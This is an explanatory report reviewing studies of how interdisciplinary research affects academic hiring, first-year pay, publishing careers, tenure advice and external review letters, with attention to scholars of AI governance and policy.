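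The longer lists contained everything in the shorter ones, so the additional articles harmed the candidate. A law article might also harm a computer scientist if the evaluators assumed its unfamiliar journal was weak. But an unknown journal in another field is not the same as a low-ranked one in the candidate's own, so they might instead see the article as a sign of range or ignore it.

The reaction may also be weaker outside economics. In *Framing Employment Research Using Behavioural Science*, Anderson (2017) ran a randomised survey of 1,011 psychology and management academics in the United Kingdom and the United States, who gave some credit to additional articles in low-rated journals. In such fields, an AI scholar would have less reason to leave minor or unfamiliar publications off a CV.

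A slightly modified version of the experiment on economists could separate all three explanations for the Italian result. Professors of computer science would judge a candidate with a weak or a strong set of machine-learning papers. Half would see only those papers, and the other half would also see four good law articles. Because the technical record stays the same, the law articles cannot make the candidate less qualified as a computer scientist.

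| Explanation | Effect of adding law articles to a weak technical record | Effect of adding them to a strong one |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about quality | Lower rating | Little change |
| Boundary maintenance | Little change | Lower rating |
| Irrelevance to the job | No change | No change |

If the penalties were as large as in Italy, 10 percentage points for weak records and 37 for strong ones, the experiment would need only about 350 professors to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller effects would require many more. Professors might also answer more generously in a survey than they vote in a meeting, where they are choosing someone they will work with for decades.

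Actual votes would be the best check, and some universities have already shared theirs with researchers. *Underrepresented Minority Faculty in the USA Face a Double Standard* (Masters-Waage, Spitzmueller and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,571 promotion and tenure decisions at five American universities. Faculty from underrepresented minorities received 7% more negative votes and were 44% less likely to receive unanimous support. If researchers could link such votes to candidates' publication lists, they could calculate how well each candidate's journals match those the department's tenured professors use. They could then test whether people the department has already hired lose votes because of a poor match, which they cannot do with the Italian data or the economists' CVs.

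## Career tracking: hiring, pay and survival

Many people with a PhD never face a tenure vote, because they do not get a tenure-track post or they leave before the review. If working across fields makes either more likely, studies of tenure decisions will miss part of the penalty. Several studies have therefore followed people from the PhD onwards, though none observed a tenure vote. They suggest that the most prestigious universities favour new professors with specialised PhD research, although departments in general hire many people from other fields.

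### First posts at top universities

Zheng and colleagues studied 32,977 professors who earned PhDs between 2005 and 2018 and took their first tenure-track posts at 355 American universities. They scored each professor's PhD research on the Rao–Stirling index. They also ranked the universities within each subfield by how well each placed its graduates as professors. In computing, for example, the top 5% was 13 universities.

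In four of five broad fields, professors with more interdisciplinary PhD research were less likely to start at a top-5% university. Each 0.1 increase on the interdisciplinarity index lowered the odds by 10.5% in the social sciences, 11.2% in physics and engineering, 12.4% in biology and health, and 13.1% in life and earth sciences. There was no clear effect in mathematics and computing.

The change in probability is smaller than these figures may suggest. If a social scientist has a 7% chance of starting at a top-5% university, an otherwise similar one who scores 0.1 higher has a 6.3% chance. The effect also weakened when Zheng and colleagues counted more universities as "top", so it seems to occur mainly in the most prestigious departments.

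The regressions adjusted for the rank of the PhD university, the adviser's record, and the candidate's papers and citations during the PhD. This should remove most of any production or citation penalty. Hiring committees may be responsible for the remaining difference, but some interdisciplinary graduates may prefer a less prestigious university that has a programme in their area.

The exception for mathematics and computing does not extend to professors with PhDs from the highest-ranked universities. Among them, interdisciplinary research was associated with a lower chance of a top post in that field too. This group is large, as 40% of the whole sample had PhDs from a top-10% university. A sociotechnical safety researcher who applies from one leading computer science department to another may therefore face the same disadvantage as a biologist.

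### Candidates who change field

According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty falls mainly on people who seek a post in the field of their PhD, and candidates who change field largely avoid it. They attribute this to how closely a candidate's research matches the department's. Professors at top universities are more specialised, and in the social sciences their average interdisciplinarity score falls from 0.40 at universities on the edge of the top 10% to 0.35 at the very top. New professors with specialised PhDs also tend to cite the same disciplines as their colleagues.

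Citing other disciplines may help a scholar who changes field. If a political scientist's papers cite a lot of machine-learning research, the candidate looks less like a colleague to a political science department, but a computer science department may take the citations as evidence that the candidate already knows the subject.

This is plausible, but the evidence that these candidates avoid the penalty is weak. Zheng and colleagues estimated the probability of each type of outcome, such as getting a post in a distant field at a top university. Interdisciplinary people are more likely to change field, which raises this probability even if top universities treat them worse. For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 specialists move to a distant field and 20 reach a top university, while 200 of 1,000 interdisciplinary graduates move and 20 reach a top university. Both groups have a 2% chance of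 this outcome, but the success rate among those who moved is 20% for specialists and 10% for interdisciplinary graduates.

A supplementary analysis avoids this problem by separating people who stayed in their field from those who moved. The table converts its results into the change in the odds of a top-10% post for each 0.1 rise in PhD interdisciplinarity.

| Field of the post | Stayed in PhD field | Moved to a close field | Moved to a distant field |
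|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and computing | −6% | +14% | −28% |
| Physics and engineering | −6% | −7% | −7% |
| Life and earth sciences | −11% | −16% | +18% |
| Biology and health | −14% | −7% | −14% |
| Social sciences | −8% | −14% | −4% |

Eight of the ten estimates for people who moved are negative, and several are as large as those for people who stayed. Only one is statistically significant, a penalty for social scientists who moved to a close field. The others may not be significant only because the groups are small. The results for mathematics and computing, including the 28% drop, are too uncertain to support any conclusion.

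It is also uncertain which professors changed field. Zheng and colleagues had no record of the PhD department for 78% of the professors they matched to dissertations, so they trained a model to predict it from the dissertation's subject labels. The model was right 86% of the time in tests. If it was equally accurate for these professors, about 11% of the sample has the wrong PhD field. Only 22% appears to have changed field, so many of those apparent changes could be classification errors.

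Changing fields does not seem to be a handicap in itself. People who had changed fields made up 29.6% of new professors at top-5% universities, compared with 22.0% in the whole sample. An AI scholar who wants a post at a leading university could therefore reasonably apply outside their PhD field.

### How often departments hire from other fields

In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore found that 37% of 107,039 American professors in post between 2011 and 2023 worked in a different field from their PhD. This is higher than the 22% in Zheng and colleagues' sample, probably in large part because Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore divided universities into 116 fields instead of 24. When they used only 10 broad areas, the figure fell to 17%.

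The rates vary widely between the fields that AI governance scholars might enter. The table also lists the average number of years between the PhD and the first tenure-track post. Law is not among the 116 fields.

| Field of the post | Share with a PhD from another field | Years to first post, other field | Years to first post, same field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 18% | 3.4 | 3.0 |
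| Philosophy | 23% | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Computer science | 28% | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Information science | 70% | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Public policy | 81% | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| International affairs | 96% | 4.7 | 4.2 |

A department with a high share of outsiders may still draw them from only a few fields. International affairs has 489 professors in the data but only 121 PhD graduates of its own in these posts, so its departments have to recruit from other fields. If most of their professors come from political science, a computer scientist would still be unusual there. Computer science exchanges many professors with computer engineering and electrical engineering, so its 28% share doesn't show that it often hires philosophers or lawyers.

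Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore estimated that, across all fields, hiring between two fields was 64% lower when the distance between their publication topics was one standard deviation greater. Small fields also hired more outsiders than large ones.

On average, people who changed field took 1.8 years longer to get a tenure-track post (7.1 years compared with 5.4). Part of this gap exists because some fields with long waits, such as immunology, also hire many outsiders. The gap was about one year in computer science and about four months in political science. Outsiders waited significantly longer in 38 of the 116 fields and significantly less in none.

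Some of the additional time goes into postdoctoral research. In computer science, 54% of the professors from other fields had been postdocs, compared with 40% of those who stayed. In information science, professors from other fields were less likely to have been postdocs (26%, compared with 37%). The postdoc figures cover only about a quarter of the professors, and a language model collected them by searching the web, so small differences may mean little. Other professors may have spent the time in visiting posts, industry or policy work.

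A delay before appointment reduces a scholar's income and security, but the tenure clock does not start until the appointment. Someone who arrives later may have more unfinished papers to publish in the first years, though some universities may give less credit for work done before the appointment.

### Changing department without changing topic

Most professors hired into a department outside their PhD field keep doing similar research. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore used a machine-learning model to place 22.5 million publications on a map of topics. They checked whether each professor's papers, before and after the appointment, were closer to the PhD field or to the new department's field.

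By this measure, 77.5% of those who changed field did not change their research. Some 42.9% had already been working on the new department's topics. A philosophy PhD who wrote mainly about fairness in machine learning and then joined an information science department would be one example. Another 34.5% continued to work on the topics of their PhD field. A further 20.0% switched from the old field's topics to the new field's, and the rest fit neither pattern.

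The method assigns each period of a career to whichever of the two fields fits better, so it can miss a large change within one field and does not identify people who combine both. A scholar whose papers are half computer science and half law might be classified as a computer scientist before and after the appointment.

Professors who changed field published 6.3% more papers in their first five years than similar colleagues who had not. This is less than one extra paper for someone who would otherwise have ten at tenure review. The analysis adjusted for the hiring field, gender, the university's prestige and the time since the PhD.

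Only people who kept their topics had the advantage. According to the study's text, they published 17% or 22% more than colleagues with PhDs in the department's own field, depending on which field's topics they worked on. The appendix gives 8% and 12%. The appendix figures fit the overall result of 6.3% better, since they average about 4% across the groups, compared with about 14% for the figures in the text. In both versions, people who switched topics published between 3% and 13% less, a difference the text describes as not significant.

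Zheng and colleagues also found higher output among researchers with more interdisciplinary PhDs. In biology and health, five years after the PhD, each 0.1 increase in PhD interdisciplinarity was associated with 0.65 more papers a year at top universities and 0.33 more elsewhere.

These results may be consistent with the production penalty that Leahey and colleagues found, because that penalty concerned the articles scientists published throughout their careers. Zheng and colleagues scored only PhD research, and Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore looked only at the change of department. Someone can write a broad dissertation, or join a new department, and then publish quickly on a narrow topic.

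Selection is another possible reason, since interdisciplinary candidates who get past sceptical hiring committees may be unusually good. A tenure committee would then see a strong group of interdisciplinary professors, even though they had found it harder to get hired than equally good specialists.

### PhD graduates missing from the hiring data

Both hiring studies include only people who obtained a tenure-track post, so neither can show whether interdisciplinary graduates are less likely to become professors. The studies also rely on the same commercial source for staff records, so they are not fully independent.

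The omission could also distort the results for top universities in either direction. The table shows one invented group of specialists and two possible groups of interdisciplinary graduates.

| | Specialists | Interdisciplinary, few hired | Interdisciplinary, many hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD graduates | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hired by any university | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Hired by a top university | 4 | 2 | 4 |
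| Top posts as a share of those hired | 10% | 10% | 7% |

Graduates in the first interdisciplinary group are half as likely as specialists to reach a top university, but a study of professors would show no difference. Graduates in the second group are as likely as specialists to reach one, but the same study would show a penalty because other universities hire them so readily. Zheng and colleagues' results could reflect the second situation, a real preference for specialists, or a mix of the two.

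Their sample also leaves out the 30% or so of otherwise suitable professors who had no usable publications from around the time of the PhD. This requirement would exclude many lawyers even if the data covered law schools. The sample includes no philosophy PhDs.

PhD students who had changed field were less likely to complete their degrees, which suggests that some people leave before they reach the job market. Xiang and colleagues cannot tell whether changing field was the cause.

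### Researchers who stop publishing

Berkes and colleagues tracked publications instead of jobs, so they could include people who never became professors. They followed 154,021 researchers who received biomedical PhDs between 1970 and 2013 and had published at least one paper around that time. They treated a career as over when someone had published nothing for five years.

Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped publishing within about eight years of the PhD. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. The next most interdisciplinary 9% also stopped earlier than the moderate group, although interdisciplinary papers were less likely to flop.

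The top 1% is about 1,500 people. Most researchers who combine fields would not belong to it, so the eight-year half-life should not be applied to all of them. The most specialised quarter also stopped earlier than the moderate group, which is hard to explain as a penalty for crossing fields.

Low paper counts may help explain why both extremes did badly. Each researcher's score is a median, so someone with a single early paper gets that paper's score, which may be very high or zero, while the median of ten papers is usually more moderate. Both ends of the scale therefore probably include many people who had published little, and they may be more likely to leave research whatever their topic. The survival curves do not adjust for the number of early papers.

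A second problem is that the publication histories come from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, so researchers who move to other fields can appear to have stopped publishing. A biostatistician who moves into AI and publishes only at machine-learning conferences for five years would count as having stopped, even if they had become a successful professor of computer science. The same would happen to a geneticist who turned to law and wrote for law reviews.

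Berkes and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing PhD fields that PubMed covers well. But that does not help once someone leaves those fields, and people whose early work drew on other disciplines seem more likely to leave. The database therefore probably exaggerates the difference between interdisciplinary and moderate researchers. Measuring by how much would require tracing the missing people in a broader database.

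Leaving research is also common in general. *Survivors in science* (2025) reports that across 16 science and engineering disciplines in 38 countries, only 29.4% of women and 33.6% of men were still publishing 19 years after they started. Some of those who stop have taken jobs where they aren't expected to publish.

Berkes and colleagues point out that a biomedical researcher who had a short postdoc might face tenure review near the eight-year mark, but this does not show that tenure committees caused the exits. The number of active researchers fell fastest in the first years after the PhD, when most of those who left would not yet have come up for tenure and many would not have had a tenure-track post.

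Among those who remained, researchers who started out more interdisciplinary than the median became less so, especially in the first few years after graduation, while the specialists broadened. Berkes and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared each person with their own earlier work, so departures alone do not explain it. A researcher who started out interdisciplinary may therefore have a fairly conventional dossier by the time of tenure review. Some may have narrowed their work to get tenure, and others may have moved on from a broad dissertation. A study that measures interdisciplinarity only at the tenure vote would miss this narrowing.

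### Pay in the first year

Lower pay could be an early sign that employers value interdisciplinary graduates less. *Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes* (Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues, 2020) uses a US government survey of new PhDs, with responses from about 688,000 people who graduated between 2001 and 2016. In 2008, the survey added questions about pay. Unlike the hiring studies, it includes people who went into industry or government.

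The researchers called a dissertation interdisciplinary if its author named a second field. By that loose standard, about 40% of dissertations in the later years qualified. They distinguished combinations of fields within one broad area, such as civil and mechanical engineering, from combinations across areas, such as robotics and economics.

Interdisciplinary graduates earned less on average than specialists in the year after the PhD, mainly because those who had combined closely related fields earned less. Graduates who had combined distant fields earned about as much as specialists. Job type seems to explain much of the difference. About 52% of graduates with closely related fields took postdocs, which tend to pay less than industry jobs, compared with 42% of those with distant fields and 41% of specialists. The pay gap narrowed when Kniffin and colleagues adjusted for field and job type.

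Kniffin and Hanks (2017) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study, *Antecedents and near-term consequences for interdisciplinary dissertators*. They estimated that interdisciplinary dissertators who graduated in 2010 earned about 2% less than other graduates, and found that the decision to take a postdoc accounted for the difference. A postdoc can be a sensible step towards a professorship, so the lower pay is weak evidence that employers undervalue these graduates.

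The result also depended on the main field. In lower-paying fields, including the humanities, graduates who added a distant field tended to earn more than specialists, but in engineering and business, which pay better, they tended to earn less. Learning machine learning might therefore raise a philosopher's pay, while adding philosophy might lower an engineer's.

Universities may give the philosopher less of this benefit than other employers would. In *First Foot Forward*, Hanks, Kniffin and colleagues found that academic pay, unlike pay in other sectors, depends particularly on a researcher's primary discipline. They found no general premium for interdisciplinary graduates.

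### AI scholars and industry offers

This difference in pay especially matters for AI scholars, because technology companies also recruit people who study AI policy and safety. A philosopher with technical skills may earn a philosopher's salary at a university when a company would offer much more. Some will leave before tenure review for that reason, whatever their department thinks of interdisciplinary work.

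Industry offers make every kind of career tracking harder to interpret. A governance scholar who joins an AI company and writes internal reports would look like a failed academic in publication data. If companies attract the strongest candidates, the scholars who stay in academia may have a lower tenure rate even if committees are fair. But departments may also promote scholars early to avoid losing them to companies, which would raise the rate.

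Of the four main studies, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's probably applies best to AI scholars, because it reports separate results for most of the departments that employ them. Outsiders are common in information science and public policy, and the extra wait there is one and a half to two years. The early exits among biomedical researchers are much less informative, because that field has longer postdocs and a different job market. Zheng and colleagues' results are relevant to political scientists and, less certainly, to computer scientists who aim for the most prestigious departments.

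All these data also predate the latest hiring in AI. Some universities now recruit for AI in several departments at once. For example, Washington University in St. Louis' *Cluster hire in AI for Modeling the Physical World and Living Systems* (2026) offered tenure-track posts in six departments, including philosophy and statistics. That search was for AI in science, not governance, but if such schemes spread, first posts may become easier to get than the older records suggest. More of any penalty would then appear at tenure review.

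The staff records behind the two hiring studies could help test this because they include each professor's rank. A researcher could compare departments by how many of their professors with PhDs from other fields rise from assistant to associate professor within seven years. The records would not show why the others left, but information science, where 70% of professors come from another field, should have enough cases to show whether outsiders are promoted less often.

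## Interviews and surveys inside departments

Interviews fill some of the gaps in staff records, which can show that a professor left in year five but not what the department chair had said in year three. They suggest that departments often steer junior faculty away from interdisciplinary work well before the tenure vote, and that the people who do this are sometimes sympathetic to such work. Interviews and surveys are much weaker evidence of how often this happens or how many people lose their jobs as a result.

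### Fifty-nine interviews at one university

Mäkinen and colleagues conducted 59 interviews at a prestigious private university in the United States with department chairs, directors of interdisciplinary centres, and untenured faculty who worked either within one discipline or across several. The interviewees came from science and engineering, the social sciences and the humanities.

The study draws on a sociological theory that institutions survive because people re-enact their norms in everyday decisions and conversations. On this view, a department can hold back interdisciplinary work without a rule against it if its members keep judging people in the usual way and telling one another that this is reasonable. Mäkinen and colleagues describe three processes through which this happens, and accounts from academics elsewhere illustrate each one.

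Evaluation and gatekeeping happen in small routines as well as in formal votes. The sociologist Leahey, who led the study of scientists' output and citations, recalls being told as an assistant professor that she was "too scattered" and needed a more focused identity to get tenure. A record of tenure decisions would not include that remark, but the remark might have led a more nervous assistant professor to drop a project. Leahey responded by studying specialisation and found that it helped scholars in almost every respect except visibility.

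Departments also justify excluding interdisciplinary work from the years before tenure, a practice Mäkinen and colleagues call "expulsion". In University Affairs' *Interdisciplinary scholarship needs to be normalized within professions*, the digital historian Ian Milligan says he tells junior historians, "Do digital scholarship, if you want, but focus on the book." Milligan wants the profession to be more open to interdisciplinary candidates, but he passes on the usual advice because he expects the historians who write external letters to look for a book.

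Scholars also respond to the norms by justifying the exclusion or by arguing that the norms should cover more. *Not real or too soft?*, the survey of software engineering researchers, includes both responses. One participant had met computer scientists who argued that the work was not computer science and belonged in psychology venues. Another urged colleagues to join programme committees and editorial boards to influence others. An AI governance scholar could similarly argue that a study of how auditors work is research on software testing.

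The three processes are plausible, and they help explain why so few tenure votes are split. If departments discourage interdisciplinary work early, many candidates will have changed direction or left before anyone votes. Physics Today's *When tenure fails* reports that tenure denials are uncommon and that candidates face an unwritten requirement to be a "good fit". Many of the faculty and administrators whom Physics Today consulted said that leaving before the review is more common than being denied tenure. People who have left are harder to interview than those who stayed.

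Interviews don't always reveal people's motives. A chair who tells an assistant professor to wait may be protecting that person from a sceptical committee, or protecting the discipline from an outsider, as the boundary maintenance account of the Italian panels would predict. A chair with either motive would probably give an interviewer the same explanation, and might believe it.

The sample is also too small to compare groups. The interviewees held four kinds of position in three broad areas, so an even spread would put about five people in each combination. That is enough to learn how a chair in the humanities might reason, but not to estimate how many chairs reason that way. Leading universities also tend to hire more specialised professors, so departments at less prestigious universities may be more relaxed about specialisation.

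### Software engineers on reviewers and colleagues

The software engineering survey is closer to AI research. Its list of topics included AI, fairness, IT ethics and the legal aspects of computing, although participants most often worked on human–computer interaction, psychology or education. Its questions covered publishing and colleagues' reactions, but not tenure.

The researchers emailed about 615 people who had published at the International Conference on Software Engineering or its associated events since 2012, and 53 (about 9%) answered. Another 20 people responded through social media, which brought in more junior researchers. Of the 73 participants, 47 had had difficulties with the review or acceptance of interdisciplinary work, and 28 had received negative feedback about their interdisciplinary focus from colleagues or other researchers.

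These proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The researchers suspect that people with bad experiences were more likely to respond. Some who ignored the email may have had no interdisciplinary work to report on.

The comments are more informative than the totals. Many participants said that reviewers or colleagues considered their work outside the scope of software engineering. One said reviewers did not see why legal questions mattered to the field, an objection that an AI governance scholar could easily encounter. A colleague told another participant, "I don't see a CS syllabus coming from you", but that participant later received four job offers.

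The most common complaint about reviewing was that reviewers lacked the necessary expertise. Fourteen of the 73 participants gave examples. One described software engineering reviewers who declared parts of a paper incorrect when a psychologist or an AI researcher had led that work. Another had a reviewer who objected that the two factors in a factorial experiment were not "equivalent", apparently without knowing what such an experiment is. The 14 raised the subject in answers to open questions, so some of the other 59 may have had the same problem without mentioning it.

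A few participants described disagreements between disciplines rather than ignorance among reviewers. One said that a grant proposal combining psychology and software engineering typically gets a reviewer from each field and fully satisfies neither. Another had received conflicting requests for revisions. A tenure committee with members from several departments could create the same problem for a candidate, even if every member were an expert.

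Some of the trouble may come more from methods than from disciplines. Participants complained that reviewers wanted more interviews than a qualitative study needs. A reviewer who distrusts interviews would also object to them in a conventional software engineering paper. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two problems. Much sociotechnical safety research uses interviews and case studies, so scholars in the field could face both.

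The researcher's identity may also matter. Twelve of the 20 participants who said they belonged to a marginalised group had received negative feedback, compared with 15 of the 51 who said they did not. The survey cannot show whether prejudice caused the difference.

Seventeen participants had changed their research direction because of feedback, ten of them because it was negative. The odds of having done so were about twelve times higher for people with 12 or fewer years of research experience than for those with more. This fits the idea that departments and reviewers influence people most early in their careers. But the experienced group includes only people who stayed in the field, and the researchers suggest that senior people may not think of a shift in focus as a change of direction.

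Participants advised newcomers to aim each paper at one discipline and make the expert in that discipline the lead author. This could help a paper get through peer review, but it could hurt an AI scholar whose committee counts first authorships. Under this approach, if a computer scientist and a lawyer write four papers together and send two to law reviews, the computer scientist will lead only the other two. Others suggested working with well-known senior colleagues, and a few recommended avoiding interdisciplinary software engineering research altogether.

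### Humanities scholars who already had tenure

Interviews give clearer support for the production penalty, because people can describe where their own time went. *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018) summarises a study in which McBee and Leahey interviewed 18 scholars of literature, history and philosophy about learning a second field. All had tenure and had won a year-long Mellon Foundation fellowship for that purpose. The researchers had approached 34 fellows, and about half took part.

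The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

| What interviewees reported | Number out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Extra mental effort | 16 |
| Difficulty presenting the work to different disciplines | 16 |
| Extra commitment to doing the second field justice | 14 |
| More time needed | 14 |
| Lack of support from colleagues or administrators | 11 |
| Fewer publications | 8 |

One philosopher who had taught himself a branch of mathematics said of his publication record, "It looks like I went into a coma or something." A colleague had jokingly asked whether he would use his fellowship to learn philosophy. He mentioned no professional harm from the joke, but he said he felt alienated from mainstream philosophy. Only three of the 18 complained about a lack of research money.

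A historian had worried for years that specialists in Jewish history would dismiss his dissertation as Russian history, and that specialists in Russian history would dismiss it as Jewish history. Fontana and colleagues suspected that a similar problem caused the low citation counts of papers balanced evenly between disciplines.

*Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research*, a set of slides by Leahey, divides the problems into production hurdles and evaluation hurdles. The interviews show how one can lead to the other. Some fellows spent extra time checking claims about the second field because they expected critics to look for mistakes, but a committee would see only that the book was late.

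An assistant professor would have less time than these fellows to absorb such a delay. But humanities scholars usually work alone, while an AI governance researcher can often ask a co-author to explain the law or check the code. The fellows had also chosen fields that were new to them. Someone with a law degree and a computer science PhD has already done much of that learning, though it will have delayed the start of their academic career.

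### Faculty surveys on rewards for interdisciplinary work

According to the Association for Interdisciplinary Studies (2023), respondents to surveys for a 2004 US National Research Council report named tenure and promotion as the biggest obstacle to interdisciplinary work by faculty. Results from recent surveys are more mixed.

The Collaborative on Academic Careers in Higher Education (COACHE), based at Harvard, runs a job satisfaction survey that many American universities use. The survey asks untenured faculty whether their university rewards interdisciplinary work in tenure decisions. North Carolina State University published its results in *COACHE 2024*, which reports that 682 of 2,102 eligible faculty took part.

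| Topic of the question | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in tenure (untenured faculty only) | 47% | 27% | 25% | 55 |
| Rewards in promotion (associate, full and professional-track professors) | 40% | 21% | 39% | 423 |
| Rewards in merit decisions | 37% | 25% | 38% | 491 |
| Department knows how to evaluate interdisciplinary work | 42% | 20% | 38% | 509 |

Untenured faculty were more positive about tenure than their colleagues were about promotion. They may have benefited from recent reforms, or they may not yet have learned how the process works. With only 55 answers, the 47% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the difference could also be due to chance. At least 89 untenured faculty took the survey, so more than a third of them did not rate this item.

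The wording makes the answers hard to interpret. Someone who disagrees that the university rewards interdisciplinary work may think that committees punish it, or only that they give no extra credit for it. An interdisciplinary candidate could be content with the second. All 53 people who answered a separate question about whether they would get tenure said yes, so some of those who saw no reward for interdisciplinary work may still have expected to succeed.

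The last row of the table is more worrying for AI scholars. Nearly four in ten of those who answered doubted that their department knew how to evaluate interdisciplinary work. The question went to faculty of all ranks, so the doubters probably include people who sit on tenure committees.

Interdisciplinary work was also among the lowest-rated subjects in NC State's *Spring 2024 COACHE Faculty Satisfaction Survey*, with an average of around 3 out of 5. Other universities report better results, but usually relative to other institutions. JMU's *2025 COACHE results infographic* (2025) lists interdisciplinary work as a strength of James Madison University. It defines a strength as a subject on which the university ranks first or second in a chosen comparison group and in the top 30% of 85 institutions. George Mason University's *COACHE Infographic 2025* (2026) appears to show the university at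 the 74th percentile for interdisciplinary work even though its average rating was below 3.

COACHE's interdisciplinary theme also covers budgets and facilities. A low score might reflect a shortage of shared laboratories, which would matter little to a philosopher who studies AI. Universities studying tenure should publish the answers to the tenure question separately, as North Carolina State does, and combine several years of answers to get a larger sample.

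### The advice to wait until after tenure

Senior academics commonly tell junior ones to establish themselves in one discipline first and cross into others after tenure. Miami University's *Advancing the Success of Interdisciplinary Senior Faculty* describes this sequence as one of four common career paths.

A scholar who follows the advice to specialize spends less time learning new fields, and the committee can judge the whole record. Specializing also helps if the tenure case fails, because a scholar whose record makes sense only to one unusual department has fewer places to apply. Milligan says that conversations about tenure are much the same in research history departments across North America, so a historian with a good book can apply to almost any of them.

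The Mellon fellows had followed this path. They still published less, and some lacked support, but they kept their jobs. One expected the new direction to delay promotion to full professor by a few years without reducing the chance of getting it. The same delay could lead to dismissal for an assistant professor.

Scholars who wait for tenure before writing about AI governance can miss the events that the field exists to study. A political scientist hired in 2020 would typically have received a tenure decision in 2026. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Someone who waited for tenure would have published nothing about the law while legislators could still change it. Historians can study the drafting later, perhaps with better archives, but by then it is too late to advise the drafters.

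Defenders of waiting reply, with some justification, that early depth in one field makes later interdisciplinary work better. Someone who has built machine-learning systems is more likely to notice when a proposed audit would be easy to cheat, and a trained lawyer will know whether a court would enforce it. Park and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their data on grants.

A scholar can have depth before getting tenure. A PhD already provides several years of specialised training, and the advice to wait for tenure adds about six more. Seniority also doesn't make a second field easy to learn, as 16 of the 18 fellows reported that it took extra mental effort. Tenured professors have more administrative work, so an assistant professor with fewer committees might learn faster. One historian of science described spending an hour on graduate applications and the next on mathematical research.

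A middle course is to work on interdisciplinary questions but publish many of the results where the home department will recognise them. *How Interdisciplinary Research Affects Tenure Decision at Elite Economics Departments* suggests that this can work, at least in economics. For an AI governance scholar in a single-discipline department, it seems better than waiting six years or ignoring the department's standards. It would suit a computer scientist who studies audits better than one whose main contribution is to legal theory.

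The advice is harder to defend when a university has hired someone specifically to work across fields. The Association for Interdisciplinary Studies cites the philosopher Michael Ruse, who compared the gap between how universities welcome these scholars and how they formally review them to a bait and switch. Benson, a geographer at the University of New Mexico, points out that suggestions for interdisciplinary work usually address the people who do it rather than the institutions that evaluate them for tenure.

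If most junior scholars wait, departments will also have little reason to change. Committees will see few interdisciplinary files and get little practice judging them, and chairs will have few successful cases to mention to assistant professors who ask. A chair's advice to wait may be right for the person who receives it and still help keep the risk in place for others.

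## External letters and mismatched reviewers

Senior academics who tell junior colleagues to wait for tenure are often thinking of the external letters, because even a supportive department cannot control what outsiders write. According to ECR Hub's *ECR Projects*, which describes a US-funded research project on these letters, administrators often regard them as the most impartial part of the file. But the usual rules exclude many of the people who know a small field best, so the department may have to ask specialists who can each judge only part of the candidate's record.

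### How departments choose letter writers

The candidate usually proposes some reviewers, and the department chair and committee propose others, mostly from their own networks. Cervato and colleagues report that most universities exclude the candidate's former advisers, collaborators and colleagues, a practice academics call the arm's-length rule. Universities typically want full professors at institutions of equal or higher standing. Some avoid academics outside the United States, who may not know how much depends on tenure review.

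The required number of letters ranges from three to 20. Harvard FAS (2021), a report by 11 tenured professors in Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, lists the minimums in 2020 as five at Cornell, seven at Berkeley, eight at Stanford and ten at Yale and Columbia. Harvard sought 12 to 15, and the professors recommended cutting that to ten.

Harvard's handbook at the time asked for letters from active scholars who were "ordinarily full professors". The department had to justify each choice and state whether the person had advised the candidate or co-written work with them. It also sent the letter writers a list of four or five other scholars for comparison. In science and engineering, some letters could come from senior researchers at companies or research institutes. Some departments followed stricter rules than the handbook's because they wrongly believed that every letter writer had to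 work at a peer institution or be good enough for tenure at Harvard.

Some requests also include the well-known question of whether the candidate would get tenure at the letter writer's own university. Of the 52 templates from top-tier research universities that Cervato and colleagues examined, 19 included a question about tenure at the letter writer's university or the candidate's. A professor's account, *What's in your tenure letters*, also describes the question as one that only some requests include. The question is awkward when the candidate was hired to work across fields, because the letter writer's university may have no such post. An AI governance scholar could be excellent at a job in an information school and still have no chance of tenure in the letter writer's philosophy department.

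### Research on what letters contain

Madera, Spitzmueller and colleagues (2024), in *External review letters in academic promotion and tenure decisions*, analysed 995 letters about 195 candidates at one research university. Some kinds of language in the letters went with better or worse committee votes in the department and at university level. That language depended more on who wrote the letter than on the candidate's gender or productivity.

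UC Merced's announcement of the study, *New Study Suggests Chance Plays a Bigger Role Than One Might Think* (2024), reports that the letter writer's gender and the prestige of their institution affected how favourable a letter was more than the quality of the candidate's research did. This is worrying, but it does not prove that the letters are worthless. The announcement describes research quality in terms of citations, journals and output. A committee can look those up itself, so a useful letter should contain something else.

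A follow-up study, *Women advocates and men critics* (2025), covers 10,056 letters about 1,748 candidates at six universities. When men and women wrote about the same candidate, the women were more positive and expressed less doubt. Candidates with a higher share of women among their letter writers received fewer negative votes from college committees and were more likely to win the provost's approval. This second result is less secure because it compares different candidates, although the researchers adjusted for discipline and productivity.

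In *Promotion letters*, Weyland calls the tone of external letters "overwhelmingly positive" and attributes this to self-selection, since academics who would have to criticise a candidate can decline to write. The article relies on experience rather than data because the letters are confidential. Schlozman's 1998 survey, *External reviews in tenure and promotions decisions*, suggests that self-selection was once limited, since 92% of the full professors asked for a letter in the previous year had agreed to write.

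If nearly all letters are positive, committees look for what is missing. Cervato and colleagues warn that readers may infer criticism from an omission. This could hurt a candidate who works across fields, because a computer scientist who does not feel qualified to discuss the candidate's law articles may not mention them.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of having a letter writer from a different field than the candidate's. The closest may be one summarised by Cervato and colleagues, in which Edema-Sillo and others searched more than 1,400 letters for language that treats some scholarship as less legitimate. They concluded that stereotyped wording might devalue the work of women and faculty of colour. A letter writer could dismiss a computer scientist's legal research in similar terms, but they did not test for that.

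The data behind *Women advocates and men critics* could probably settle the question. Candidates had nearly six letters each on average, so a researcher could compare letters about the same candidate from people inside and outside the candidate's field.

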